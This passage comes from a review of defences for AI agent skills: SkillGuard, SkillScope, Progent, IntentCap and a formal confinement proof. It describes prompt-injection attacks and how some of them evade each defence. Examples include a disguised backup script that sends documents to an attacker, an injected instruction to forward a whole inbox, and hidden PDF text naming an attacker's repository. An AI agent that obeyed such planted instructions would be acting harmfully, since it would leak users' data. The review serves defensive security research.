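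Pan and colleagues say in one passage that SkillGuard asks the user about undeclared actions, and in another that it blocks them, as it does in the tests. Blocking is safer because people readily approve prompts, but it also stops legitimate actions that the skill's author forgot to list. Because the policy applies to the whole session, a network permission from a mail skill would apparently also cover an upload by the PDF skill.

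Shell commands need an extra step because a command like `python scripts/extract.py` doesn't show what the script does. SkillGuard gives the command and any script it mentions to a small, read-only second agent. The agent lists the capabilities they need, and SkillGuard checks that list against the policy. If extract.py posts data to a website, SkillGuard blocks the command before it starts, since the manifest above doesn't allow that. It also blocks the command if the analysis fails. The agent predicts the capabilities from reading the code, so a script that downloads its harmful code later could get past the check.

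Pan and colleagues tested whether SkillGuard's 21 predefined resource types were broad enough, using 1,260 skills, 20 from each of skillsmp's 63 categories. Two researchers marked every instruction to act on a particular resource, such as a file or a web page, and found at least one in 784 skills. Of the 1,408 resources they recorded, 1,407 (99.93%) fitted one of the 21 types. Skill authors could therefore name nearly every resource their skills use. But types as broad as "file" and "web" are bound to cover most instructions, and the test doesn't show whether they are narrow enough to be useful as limits.

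The attack test used SkillInject, a benchmark that adds malicious instructions to ordinary skills. A contextual injection blends in. In a skill for Word documents, for example, it told the agent to make a backup with a script that actually sent the document to an attacker. An obvious injection is blunter, and in the same skill it told the agent to run a script that downloads and executes remote code. The researchers ran 50 skills on each of three agents, without SkillGuard and then with it:

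| Agent and model | Contextual attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39, then 27 | 28, then 18 | 39, then 39 (of 42) |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12, then 3 | 24, then 7 | 40, then 32 (of 41) |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 2, then 1 | 3, then 2 | 29, then 29 (of 41) |
| All three | 35.3%, then 20.7% | 36.7%, then 18.0% | 87.1%, then 80.6% |

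With SkillGuard on, more than half of the contextual attacks that had worked without it still succeeded, as did about half of the obvious ones. Pan and colleagues found that these attacks were typically of two kinds. Some reused permissions that the skill had declared. For example, one told an email skill to forward the whole inbox, which needs the same permissions as sending a single message. Others, such as an instruction to replace politically sensitive words in a document, changed only the content of a permitted action. Both kinds succeeded even though SkillGuard enforced the manifest correctly, because the manifest allowed the actions they used.

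Pan and colleagues suggest limiting network permissions to named sites. This would stop a skill from uploading data to an unlisted server, but not from forwarding the user's inbox through the mail service it is supposed to use.

Only Codex completed fewer tasks with SkillGuard, losing eight. The researchers suggest that some manifests lacked a capability that the task needed. They had written these manifests by hand after studying the skills, so ordinary skill authors would probably leave out more. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on speed depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Claude Code tended to stop and finished 43% sooner, while Codex made new plans and took nearly twice as long.

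The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on the protection, because they approved every declared request and a real user might refuse some. That is fair when an attacker inserts an instruction into a skill whose permissions were declared honestly, but not when the skill is malicious from the start, because its author also writes the manifest and can list network access there.

### Permissions for a task

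*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) judges a skill's actions against the user's request instead of a manifest. A sensitive action is over-privileged if the request didn't authorise it or if the task would have succeeded without it. For example, uploading a scanned invoice to an online text-recognition service is over-privileged if the user never agreed to send it anywhere, even if the skill can't read it any other way. If the user wants the total from only one invoice in a folder, reading the others is also over-privileged, even if the user allowed the skill to read them all.

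SkillScope applies this test before anyone uses the skill:

1. It maps the instructions and scripts as a graph of actions. A model picks out those that may not fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. A model writes user requests that should lead an agent to each suspicious action.
3. SkillScope runs each request twice in an isolated environment, once normally and once without the action. A model then judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still met the user's goal.
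4. It rewrites SKILL.md so that the agent takes the action only when the user's request calls for it. If the action is inside a script, SkillScope splits the script.

A marketplace could run SkillScope on each new version of a skill, using about 47,000 tokens per skill. Wu and colleagues tested it on 200 skills that people had labelled, half of them over-privileged. SkillScope found 95 of the 100 over-privileged skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. Its rewriting cut over-privileged actions in those 95 skills from 472 to 54, or by 88.6%, counting actions separately for each task. That figure excludes 35 cases that SkillScope failed to detect. If those continued unchanged, the reduction was about 82%.

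The agents still completed all 249 legitimate tasks with the rewritten skills. When the researchers deleted the suspicious actions instead, the agents completed only 144, because some of those actions were necessary for other requests.

However, the agent's model reads the new conditions in SKILL.md and decides whether they apply, and no code outside the model enforces them. Some of the 54 remaining cases arose because the model overlooked a condition among the other instructions. Any action that SkillScope didn't flag runs as before, since SkillScope has no list of declared permissions to compare it with.

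Progent enforces its policy in code. It sits between the agent and its tools and checks every call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages only to Alice, for example. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns an explanation, so the agent can try something else.

A model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside text. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the policy might need an update. It reads the result and drafts a new policy only if it decides the policy might need one.

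Ordinary code then determines whether the draft would widen the agent's permissions. Let *C*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if *C*(*P′*) ⊆ *C*(*P*), and Progent applies it automatically. To test this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values satisfy a logical formula. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that *P′* would accept and *P* would reject. If the old rule allowed Slack messages to anyone and the new one allows them only to Alice, no such arguments exist. If the solver finds any, the update is an expansion and needs approval.

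Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in tool results. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The researchers got both results even though they automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. They report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent, but they show this in charts without exact figures. On AgentDojo, they allowed non-sensitive read-only tools throughout, which made ordinary tasks easier to complete but means the test shows little about whether Progent can limit what an agent reads.

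*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system that also restricts where each value in a tool call may come from. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs, save them as spreadsheets and open one issue in a named GitHub repository. Hidden text in one of the PDFs names an attacker's repository instead. IntentCap lets text from the PDF fill the body of the issue, but only the user's request can supply the repository name.

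IntentCap builds each permission from four sources. The user's request supplies the goal, files, destinations and approvals, while the skill supplies the steps. The tool's description supplies the form of the call, and the results of earlier calls supply data. A model combines these into a lease, which permits one action and expires after use. Deterministic code then checks that each value came from the right source and that the lease stays within the user's request. If either check fails, it denies the action.

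These rules would make some ordinary requests harder. If a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in Alice's email, and one of them is to send a Slack message, the user would have to approve that message separately because the email can't authorise it.

The evaluation of IntentCap is preliminary. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four existing benchmarks. The checker accepted no unsafe actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks on legitimate ones. When the researchers let all four sources fill any value, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have denied, which suggests that separating the sources matters. But the replay tested only the checker's decisions. The researchers leave to future work how often attacks succeed against a working agent, how much delay checking adds, and how well IntentCap resists attacks designed to defeat it.

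The results can't be used to rank these systems because the tests differ. SkillInject puts attacks in the skill itself, while Progent's benchmarks put them in the data that tools return. SkillScope's count includes unnecessary actions that nobody intended as attacks, and IntentCap's replay has no baseline attack rate without the defence.

### What a proof of confinement covers

Tests can't rule out an attack that nobody tried, so a proof is useful. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that a skill can't gain authority beyond what its declared capabilities give it, directly or through other components. If the PDF skill declares only access to an invoices folder, no sequence of steps can give it the SSH keys.

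The proof applies in a capability-safe environment, where code can reach a resource only through a reference passed to it. An ordinary Python script on a laptop doesn't meet that condition until something else removes its ambient authority. Bhardwaj's attacker model also assumes a perfect sandbox, much as proofs about security protocols assume unbreakable encryption, so the result doesn't cover kernel flaws or any behaviour the model leaves out.

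Even if all the assumptions hold, the proof shows only that a skill stays within the capabilities it declares. If the PDF skill declares network access and uploads every invoice to its author, the theorem still holds. Whether a PDF tool should have network access depends on what the user wants from it, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Bhardwaj also tested an analysis tool, SkillFortify, on 540 skills, half of them malicious. Judging by its reported scores, it caught about 250 of the 270 malicious skills and raised no false alarms. One of its more elaborate methods, which traces how information flows through a skill, found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. The detection score is separate from the proof, because a skill can do harm without exceeding its declaration.

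### One upload under five systems

Suppose the user asks for the total on an invoice, and the PDF skill tries to upload the invoice to an outside address. The skill's manifest, if it has one, doesn't list network access. The outcome depends partly on whether the model runs an upload command or extract.py makes the connection.

| System | The model runs an upload command | extract.py uploads the file |
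|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Not covered, unless the command runs inside an MCP server | The firewall blocks it if the script is part of a server |
| SkillGuard | Blocked, because the manifest doesn't list it | Blocked if the mini-agent notices it in the code |
| SkillScope | The rewritten instructions tell the model to skip it | The rewriting separates the upload from the rest of the script, if the analysis found it |
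| Progent | Blocked, unless the rule for the shell is too broad | Not detected once a rule allows the script to run |
| IntentCap | Denied, because the user named no destination | Operating-system rules built from the lease should block it |

Like Claude Code's permission rules, Progent checks the command that starts a script but not the connections the script makes. IntentCap can have the operating system enforce its leases as limits on files, programs and network connections. Zheng and colleagues tested those limits only as part of a set of 38 checks, so there is little evidence of how well the limits work with real scripts.

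If a malicious author adds network access to the manifest, the declaration no longer prevents the upload. AgentBound would still ask the user to approve the address, and SkillGuard is designed to ask before a dangerous action, so both then depend on a person reading the prompt. The three task-based systems don't rely on the manifest, and the user still asked only for a total.

Suppose the user wants the invoice sent to an accountant. SkillGuard, as tested, would block the upload because the skill's author hadn't foreseen it. SkillScope's condition would allow it. Progent's first policy could allow only that recipient, and IntentCap could issue a lease for one upload to the address the user gave. Permissions for a task handle this case better because the person who wants the upload has authorised it.

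### When a model writes the policy

Task-based permissions can be unsafe because the model writing them can make mistakes too. It may misread the request, grant a tool that the task doesn't need, or follow an instruction planted in the text it reads. The resulting policy could then authorize an unsafe action.

Shi and colleagues reply that their model can't widen a policy by itself. Even if an injected instruction causes it to add a tool for sending email, the solver detects the expansion and Progent prompts for approval. Zheng and colleagues go further and assume that an attacker may fully control the model. The model can propose any lease, but the checker accepts only those that the user's request supports. Both designs are meant to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

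The reply is weakest for Progent's first policy, because the solver can only compare one policy with another and so can't flag a first policy that is too broad. That policy is also the least exposed to attackers, since the model writes it from the user's request alone. In the AgentDojo test, using the first policy without updates reduced the share of attacks that succeeded to 2.5%. The share fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, whereas most Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt they see.

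Progent rarely asks for approval, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. A user might therefore read those requests more carefully than a long series of routine ones. Shi and colleagues also tried attacks aimed at the policy writer, including text that told it to allow all tools, and still approved every expansion. The attack success rate rose only slightly, but they used a fixed set of three attack methods, and a determined attacker could keep looking for others.

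The solver can't check whether narrowing the agent's permissions makes sense. If a planted instruction leads the model to remove a tool that the task needs, Progent applies the change automatically. The attacker gains no access, but the agent may not be able to finish the user's task.

SkillGuard's mini-agent is more exposed because it reads scripts that an attacker may have written. The attacker could write in a comment in extract.py that the upload is harmless. Nothing else in SkillGuard checks whether the mini-agent's list is complete, and Pan and colleagues didn't report any attacks aimed at the mini-agent. SkillScope's judge also reads material that a malicious publisher may control. Wu and colleagues require it to cite evidence for each verdict, which makes unsupported answers less likely, but a model still makes the judgement.

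People also make mistakes with permissions, as many Android developers did. Researchers who had studied the skills closely wrote the manifests that caused Codex to complete eight fewer tasks. A policy written by a model is therefore worth using if it is better than the one a skill's author or a busy user would write, and if something more reliable than a model limits its errors. Progent and IntentCap limit such errors more reliably than SkillGuard's mini-agent or SkillScope's rewritten instructions do.

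### Which designs depend on the skill standard

Vendors could adopt the task-based designs without changing the skill format. SkillScope writes its conditions in SKILL.md as ordinary instructions. Progent works with the agent's tools and needs no information about skills. IntentCap requires a larger change, but only to the runtime, which must track where each piece of text came from.

SkillGuard keeps its manifest in a separate file, so an author can add one to a skill today. SkillGuard runs through hooks, which are commands that a runtime can execute before each tool call, so it works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI without changes to them. But the manifest doesn't protect users who haven't installed SkillGuard. It would matter in a public marketplace only if the standard had a common permission field and runtimes enforced it. SkillFortify's guarantee also depends on declared capabilities,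 which few published skills have. AgentBound needs no change to skills, but it does need a manifest for each MCP server and a runtime that starts servers inside its container.
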